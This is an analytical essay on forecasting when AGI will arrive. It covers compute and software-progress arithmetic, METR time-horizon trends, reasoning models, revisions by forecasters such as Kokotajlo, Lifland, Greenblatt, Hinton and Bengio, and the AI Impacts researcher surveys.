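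Recent growth has been faster than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms, is much harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which partly relies on finding newer models that match older ones with less computing power, gives a main estimate of sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

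| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Wait for a ten-billion-fold increase | Saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 10 years | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 8.5 years | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 5.9 years | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 4.2 years | 5 months |

Halving the wait requires a 100,000-fold gain in every row. Faster growth shortens the wait and the time a given gain saves by the same proportion, so the required gain is always the square root of the remaining gap.

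The growth of computing power might also slow. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, developers have been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs longer than nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and the trend reaches that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. With tenfold software progress a year, the wait in the table would then rise from 5.9 years to 6.4, cancelling most of the time a tenfold invention would save.

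The square-root rule also means that a short timeline is much easier to halve than a long one. The Metaculus median of April 2030 is about 3.4 years away. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year until then, the remaining gap is about 9,000-fold, and a gain of about 95-fold would halve the wait, which is within the range of estimates for the transformer. With 50-fold annual growth, halving the wait would take a gain of about 700-fold. So an invention as good as the transformer could conceivably halve the Metaculus timeline if it worked at full scale almost immediately.

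### Automated research as a rate gain

A rate gain is a lasting rise in the speed of progress. If growth goes from tenfold a year to a hundredfold, the exponent doubles and a ten-year wait falls to five. If only the growth factor doubles, from tenfold to twentyfold, the wait falls to 7.7 years. A later change saves less time. If the exponent doubles after four years, the remaining six years of progress take three, and the total wait is seven.

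The transformer partly sped up the rate of progress, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain of a series of ever-larger modern transformers over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Combined with 4.1-fold annual growth in computing power, this makes LSTM-equivalent compute grow 6.7-fold a year. That faster growth shortens the wait for any distant level of LSTM-equivalent compute by about a quarter, in addition to the time saved by the initial jump. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series has a constant twofold efficiency advantage.

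AI that does AI research is the main candidate for a larger increase in the rate of progress, because better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and by the end of the period research is ten times as fast for the same computing power. The first half of the model's capability scale takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three.

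Computing power grows throughout, so AI's contribution to research accounts for only part of that acceleration. If research productivity stayed at its starting level, the same equation would give a total of about 30 months instead of 18. Even a tenfold speedup of research cuts this wait by only 40%, because most of the speedup comes near the end. The tenfold speedup is also an assumption of the model, so the result is not evidence that one will happen.

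Faster software research does not directly speed up chip factories. If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year and software progress is now tenfold a year, halving the wait requires software progress of 500-fold a year. That is 2.7 times today's rate on a logarithmic scale.

A large one-time increase in research effort may raise the level of AI software efficiency without making it grow faster afterward. AI laboratories have increased their headcount by about 140% a year since ChatGPT, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), so part of today's progress depends on research effort continuing to grow. Economists describe this with a parameter r, where doubling all the research ever done multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, a hundredfold increase in total research brings a hundredfold gain, which comes quickly but is equal to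 only two years of progress at tenfold growth a year.

For progress to keep accelerating without more chips, each improvement in AI has to add enough research effort to bring the next improvement sooner. In the simplest models, this happens when r is above 1, and the acceleration dies out when r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that many of them are based on software progress of only threefold a year, which would make r too low. But they also leave out gains that appear only when training runs get bigger, which would make r too high.

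Forethought tries to show how much the second problem matters, using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as budgets grew, but only about every 13 months when training runs were held at a small fixed size, and almost all of that slower progress still came from the transformer. This suggests that automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would progress much more slowly than the historical trend. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide, since today's much larger budgets could allow inventions that nobody could have tested before.

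Data could be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but probably wouldn't stop it. One reason for optimism, mentioned in the Dwarkesh Podcast post, is that automated researchers could test many of the past improvements in data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

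The Epoch AI article lowers its estimate of the likelihood of a runaway acceleration because of these limits. It still gives roughly a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, software will improve by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, in a year. That is the gain needed to halve the wait in the ten-billion-fold example.

### An insight that blocks everything else

The best case for a single breakthrough halving the wait abandons the assumption that more effective compute is enough. Suppose that AGI needs both ten more years of scaling and an insight that nobody has yet. Researchers can work on both at once, so

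wait = the longer of (years of scaling, years until the insight)

If the insight would otherwise take 20 years to find, finding it today cuts the wait for AGI from 20 years to 10. Its compute-equivalent gain is irrelevant, because no amount of computing power could have replaced it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, both think language models are missing something of this kind. *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about AI that works more like a brain, argues that most of the work is in making such a system "relevant at all". If so, researchers might see few useful results until shortly before AGI, and a breakthrough could remove most of the remaining wait. One objection to the essay is that developers could combine the new approach with language models, which would make its arrival more gradual.

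Finding the insight saves less time if something else then holds up progress. If scaling needs 15 years instead of 10, finding the insight cuts the wait only from 20 years to 15. Other missing insights would also cause delays. If there are half a dozen, as Carmack suggests, finding one would leave five.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this makes it distant. He lists landmarks on the way to current models, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, and then applies Lindy's law. By this rule of thumb, something that has lasted s years has a probability of s / (s + t) of lasting another t years. The transformer has gone nine years without an equally important successor, so the median wait for one is nine more years, with a 25%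 chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

The same rule gives a 25% chance that the next transformer will take more than 27 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. He does argue that the growing number of AI researchers should make the wait shorter than Lindy's law implies. That seems reasonable, but the rule gives only a very rough date, and it doesn't show whether the next big invention will be the one that AGI needs.

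His other argument, which matters more for the question of halving, is that new paradigms have helped scaling continue when older methods stopped making good use of extra computing power. The long-run trend of AI progress already includes these paradigms, so extrapolating it assumes that more will come. Moving the date earlier by the full value of each new one would count it twice. Only an unusually large or early invention should shorten the forecast. Someone who believes that AGI depends on one missing insight should make a much larger revision if somebody finds it.

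Alexander also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and developers now have the data centers. If he is right, the next such invention could have its full effect much sooner than the transformer did.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

History gives some idea of how often one invention puts a technology far ahead of its trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the previous rate. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200, that counted as 100 years of progress.

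Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of more than a century of progress that clearly departed from the earlier pattern. Ten events caused these jumps, and Grace (2020) counts another five that caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable about 2,000 years in message speed.

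The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is best treated as a rough upper limit for technology in general. Many of the trends cover centuries, and on average a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century, or about 1% per decade. Of the new records in the data, 1.4% were such jumps. If AI set four records a year, that would imply a 43% chance of one within a decade. The yearly figure is probably the better guide, because measuring a technology more often doesn't make a breakthrough more likely.

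By this standard the transformer was not a large jump. Even a 77-fold gain equals only about four and a half years of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, also fell short of ten years' progress on its own trend, as did every chess program between 1984 and 2018.

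However, AI Impacts' ten-year threshold can exclude inventions that matter to a short forecast. In a field already moving fast, a jump worth two years of progress would halve a four-year timeline but be too small to count.

Several inventions also sped up later progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. A similar speedup in the growth of effective compute would more than halve the wait for AGI.

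## Reasoning models and the forecasts of 2024 to 2026

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Like the transformer seven years earlier, the technique changed how developers build language models. Over the next two years, several prominent forecasters moved their AGI dates later and then earlier again. There are now enough measurements to ask whether the technique gave AI a one-time jump or lastingly faster progress.

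### How o1 and o3 worked

An ordinary language model starts answering immediately. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning first. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The method doesn't require anyone to write out solutions, and it also suits programming, because automatic tests can check whether the code works.

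With this training, o1 learned to check its steps and abandon approaches that weren't working. Its scores also rose when it had longer to think, so developers could improve results by using more computing power when the model answered, as well as during training.

OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. It solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had exceeded 2%. It also scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored about 5%, but that run used 172 times as much computing power as another that scored 75.7%.

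The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was weaker than the December results suggested. It scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it, and 53% on ARC-AGI at the medium setting when the benchmark's organizers did. The December scores are still useful evidence for forecasters because they showed what the method could do at great expense.

### Rivals within four months

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1's debut. It published the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a description of how it was trained. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 then on sale. DeepSeek also trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with no human examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71%. Google had released a reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic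 released one in February 2025.

OpenAI's rivals knew from o1 that the approach worked, and without that knowledge they would probably have needed more than four months. But DeepSeek had described the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. By being first, OpenAI probably saved the field some months rather than several years.

### Chollet's move from ten years to five

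François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practiced, and he had long argued that language models mostly reuse what they have memorized. In 2025, according to widely repeated accounts, he cut his estimate of the wait for AGI from about ten years to about five. The figures seem to come from conversation, without probabilities, so they may not be median estimates. If the ten-year estimate dates from 2024, his predicted arrival date moved about four years earlier, from 2034 to 2030.

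Chollet's reason is easier to confirm than the numbers. When o3's scores came out, he wrote that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. He regarded the lack of this ability as a major obstacle. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy puzzles.

Halving the expected wait makes sense for someone who believed, as he did, that AGI required an ability that AI still lacked. Forecasters who already expected language models to learn to reason would have needed to change their estimates much less.

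### A level gain or a rate gain

The best record of progress before and after o1 comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of this form:

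chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is one-half.

After a level gain, the horizon would return to its old doubling time, but after a rate gain it would keep doubling faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks produced somewhat faster growth than the original set:

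| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress clearly sped up, but METR gives no interval for the period since 2024, and none of its periods begins with o1. The latest period starts more than eight months before o1's release, and in those months Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, set records.

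In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He noted that a "one-time bump" at o3's release, followed by roughly normal progress, would also fit the data.

At the time, METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, which was released 113 days later. That implies a doubling time of 204 days, almost exactly the old rate. The revised tasks raised the two horizons to 121 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 137 days. Two models are far too few to establish whether the doubling time had shortened, and the answer changed when the tasks did.

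Later models give a better test. Suppose that o3 was a one-time jump and that the horizon then went back to doubling every 196 days.

| Model | Horizon expected after a one-time jump | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.7 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
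| GPT-6 Astra (by November 2026) | 16 hours at most | about a work week |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives those for GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 results are compatible with a level gain, but by late 2026 the best horizon was at least 2.5 times what a level gain would predict. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

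The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, the doubling time could be wrong too.

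So the rate gain on these tasks has lasted, but reasoning models may not be the only cause. Spending was also growing, and by 2026 AI was doing some of the research. The rate gain may also end after a few years, which would make it equivalent to one large level gain. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can quickly raise that amount tenfold, and then tenfold again, but after that it has to buy more chips. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that compute for reinforcement learning has recently grown about tenfold a year, and predicts a slowdown for this reason.

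It also isn't clear how far the gain extends beyond work whose results can be checked. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

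In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. If real work were instead improving at METR's latest rate, it would be only about 18 months behind, since a 33-fold gap is about five doublings.

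### The AI 2027 authors change direction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Both had published AGI dates for years. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call top-expert-dominating AI. The medians through January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row follows from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

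| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Reasoning models did not bring Kokotajlo's date forward. He kept his median at 2027 after o1 and o3, then moved it to 2028 in February 2025, weeks after R1 came out. Lifland had persuaded him that AI could do very well on benchmarks and still be some way from automating real work. He thought slower gains from pretraining had probably influenced him too. His largest recorded cut was in 2020, the year of GPT-3, when his estimate went from roughly 2050 to 2030, although the 2030 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

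In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their forecasting model. He also cited "downlift", apparently a reference to a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

Several newspaper articles exaggerated these revisions by comparing the new medians with 2027, the scenario's date for AGI. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were already later at the time. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's had moved about three and a half.

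Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario is slowed to match, its takeoff falls between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which would give a takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier mostly because of evidence about programming. METR's revised trend was faster, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years of human work to one, at 80% reliability. That removes 1.6 doublings,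 or about six months at his new rate.

Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a shift of several years in his median was small compared with his uncertainty.

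### Greenblatt after GPT-5, and Karpathy's decade

Greenblatt forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated, which might happen before or after AGI by other definitions. At the start of 2025, he gave it a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, after GPT-5's release, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

He had thought it plausible that large increases in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by then, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The first revision corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.53 and the second to about 0.82. It makes sense that his estimate for the earlier date fell more, because he thought automation by 2029 would probably require unusually fast progress. He moved his forecast later because progress had sped up less than it might have, though he still described it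 as somewhat faster than the historical rate.

Greenblatt then expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one week, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should reach two weeks by about March 2027. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), someone who appears to be Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

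Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew bigger headlines than either of them in October 2025 when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was at least a decade away. He used the term to mean roughly a system that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Karpathy thought AI agents were still unreliable and that companies were exaggerating what they could do. Karpathy rejected the idea that his forecast was gloomy, writing that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

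He gave no probability and didn't present the decade as a change of mind, so the interview wasn't a revision like Greenblatt's. It gave outsiders a very well-informed engineer's opinion but little new evidence about AI. His doubts about agents have held up better than a reader of METR's trend might expect. In late 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

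### Learning or overreaction

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also changed direction. In April 2026, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked forecasts from 13 named people, FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus crowd. It included only forecasts of something close to AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, the forecasts from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Every forecast revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

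The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several of these forecasters have worked together, and many rely on METR's data, so they are partly reacting to the same few measurements. FutureSearch also grouped the forecasts into four dates and admits that some of the definitions are a stretch.

A reversal isn't a sign of bad forecasting in itself. If someone gives an event a 25% chance and revises consistently, the squares of all the later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to

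0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875

by the time the answer is known. A ten-point revision like Greenblatt's contributes only 0.01. He could make 18 revisions of that size, in any mixture of directions, without exceeding what a consistent forecaster should expect.

In 2025, the forecasters who had expected reinforcement learning to cause a sharp acceleration did not see one, so they were right to push their dates back. They may have pushed them slightly too far, because METR later revised its tasks and GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%. In early 2026, new models beat the forecasts by a wide margin. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted on 14 January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best horizon was about 40 hours.

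Cotra had mostly extrapolated the slower long-run trend, so she reacted too little to the recent acceleration. Todd found the same error in most of the forecasts he scored over 18 months, including his own (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Overreaction is therefore a poor explanation for the earlier dates forecasters gave in spring 2026. A forecaster who had given more weight in 2025 to the fast trend since 2024 could have avoided some of the revisions in both directions.

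### The revisions of November 2026

The next revision was much larger. In early November METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic, estimating that progress on a set of benchmarks had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence.

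On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In January, Lifland's median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI had been nine years away.

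Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely accepted METR's findings at first but came to think that people were revising too quickly. His main objections are that:

- faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master fields where data are harder to collect;
- Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration;
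- a sevenfold increase in researchers' speed, which he had used in his own earlier analysis, would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3. The comparison is imperfect because the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but the result is still a good reason to doubt the sevenfold figure and any forecast that depends on it.

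Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people were right to move their forecasts earlier, but that some have gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He also suspects many of the revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

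If he is right, METR's report prompted people to revise their forecasts in November, but most of the justification came from elsewhere. Tadepalli's objections apply mainly to the size of the revision and are strongest against the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

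## Geoffrey Hinton's revised estimate and the researcher surveys of 2022 and 2023

Kokotajlo and Lifland had been publishing AGI dates for years, so anyone can check how much their dates changed with each revision. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, seems to have had no such record when he announced in spring 2023 that he expected AGI much sooner than he used to. In a survey of AI researchers that October, the median date was 13 years earlier than in the same survey in 2022. Hinton may have influenced some of the researchers, but they had plenty of other reasons to change their answers.

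### From several decades to 5–20 years

In March 2023, Hinton told CBS News that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years. Futurism's *It's not inconceivable* quotes him as adding, "And now I think it may be 20 years or less." Soon afterward he left Google, where he had worked for a decade, to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. He now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

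The middle of Hinton's range fell by more than half, from at least 35 years to about 12. But he never gave a median, and he described his old view only after he had abandoned it.

BNN Bloomberg's *50 50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that he began to think differently about "these digital intelligences we're building" in spring 2023. In interviews and talks that year, he gave two main reasons for the change.

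The first is that digital systems can share what they learn. A developer can train thousands of copies of a neural network on different data, then combine the changes to their weights so that every copy gains what the others have learned. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike. They have to put their knowledge into sentences, which carry far less information than the weights of a large model.

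Hinton also concluded that backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each weight to reduce a network's errors, might be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he thought the largest language models had about a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. He had previously assumed that the brain's method was better and that making AI more like the brain would improve it.

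One objection is that a language model is trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Backpropagation may be very good at packing knowledge into few connections but still worse than the brain at learning from a few examples. Neither reason implies an arrival date for AGI. For years before 2023, developers had been combining what different copies of a network learned, so the new evidence must have been how well the latest models worked. U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) connects Hinton's warnings to the rapid development of models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM.

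Hinton's statement still deserved more weight than most announcements in the earlier cases. He had left his employer and wasn't raising money, and *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) describes him as having serious second thoughts about his own work. But anyone who had already used GPT-4 and knew how such models learn had seen much of the same evidence.

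In April 2025 Hinton gave CBS a range of 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". In calendar years, his range had hardly changed, moving from 2028–2043 to 2029–2044, and ten years from April 2025 is close to the middle of both. He nevertheless said that AI had developed even faster than he expected, and PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* calls the revision a significant acceleration.

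### Bengio's revision

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also shortened his estimate in 2023. He told a US Senate subcommittee that July that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a summary of published forecasts, quotes his "95% confidence interval" of 5 to 20 years until superhuman intelligence.

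Hinton's range has the same endpoints, but Bengio's is a much stronger claim because he attached a 95% probability to it, while Hinton attached none. If the remaining 5% is split evenly, Bengio gave only a 2.5% chance that superhuman AI would take more than 20 years. In October 2025 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the dangers he had in mind could very plausibly arrive in five to ten years, and that people should feel some urgency in case they were only three years away.

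### The same survey before and after

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences almost identical questions. One was when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when machines will be able to outperform workers in this way in every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what will be feasible and ignore whether anyone will adopt it.

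| Survey dates | Respondents | Response rate | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates come from the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and differ by a year or two from some of the figures first published.

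Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by about a third, from about 37 years to 24. Chance differences between the samples probably don't explain the fall. If opinion hadn't changed, there would have been about a one-in-10,000 chance of seeing a fall that large among respondents who saw one version of the question.

DALL-E 2, PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato appeared in spring 2022, as the Metaculus timeline halved. The 2022 survey began after that, yet the researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was only one year earlier than in 2016. Either the advances impressed the researchers much less than they impressed the forecasters, or the researchers' estimates had moved later after 2016 and then moved earlier again.

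The surveys also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. A proportional cut in waiting times could partly explain why this shift was so much smaller than the 13-year fall, because it moves near dates less than distant ones. If every wait shrinks by a third, a task that was six years away in 2022 is four years away in 2023, so its date moves from 2028 to 2027.

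AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates moved earlier again. The results were slow to appear, and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still used 2047 as the median from the latest large survey, a figure based on responses that were then two and a half years old.

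### Why Hinton can't take the credit

ChatGPT came out less than four months after the 2022 survey closed. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that judges credited it with reaching five of the survey's milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, the same month as Hinton's CBS interview. Researchers could try both models themselves, and many must have noticed how wrong their expectations had been.

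Their forecasts probably needed correcting anyway. Alexander found that the 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents had predicted too late a date for all nine milestones that AI had reached by the time he checked. They even expected that AI wouldn't play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though he dates that ability to 2019.

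He suggests that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. If the event happens in 2022, someone who always answers "six years" will be right in 2016 but wrong when asked again in 2022. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if respondents had kept giving the same wait.

Most of the respondents were also different people. Only 45 of those who answered in 2022 had answered in 2016, and in 2023 AI Impacts surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two. The change in respondents probably explains little of the fall, because researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. The largest difference between groups reported in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected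 high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if their share of the sample had risen by ten percentage points, the combined date would have been only about a year earlier.

Surveying the same people again would better test whether individuals had changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a small survey of this kind from 2019, which included some respondents from 2016. Their median date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

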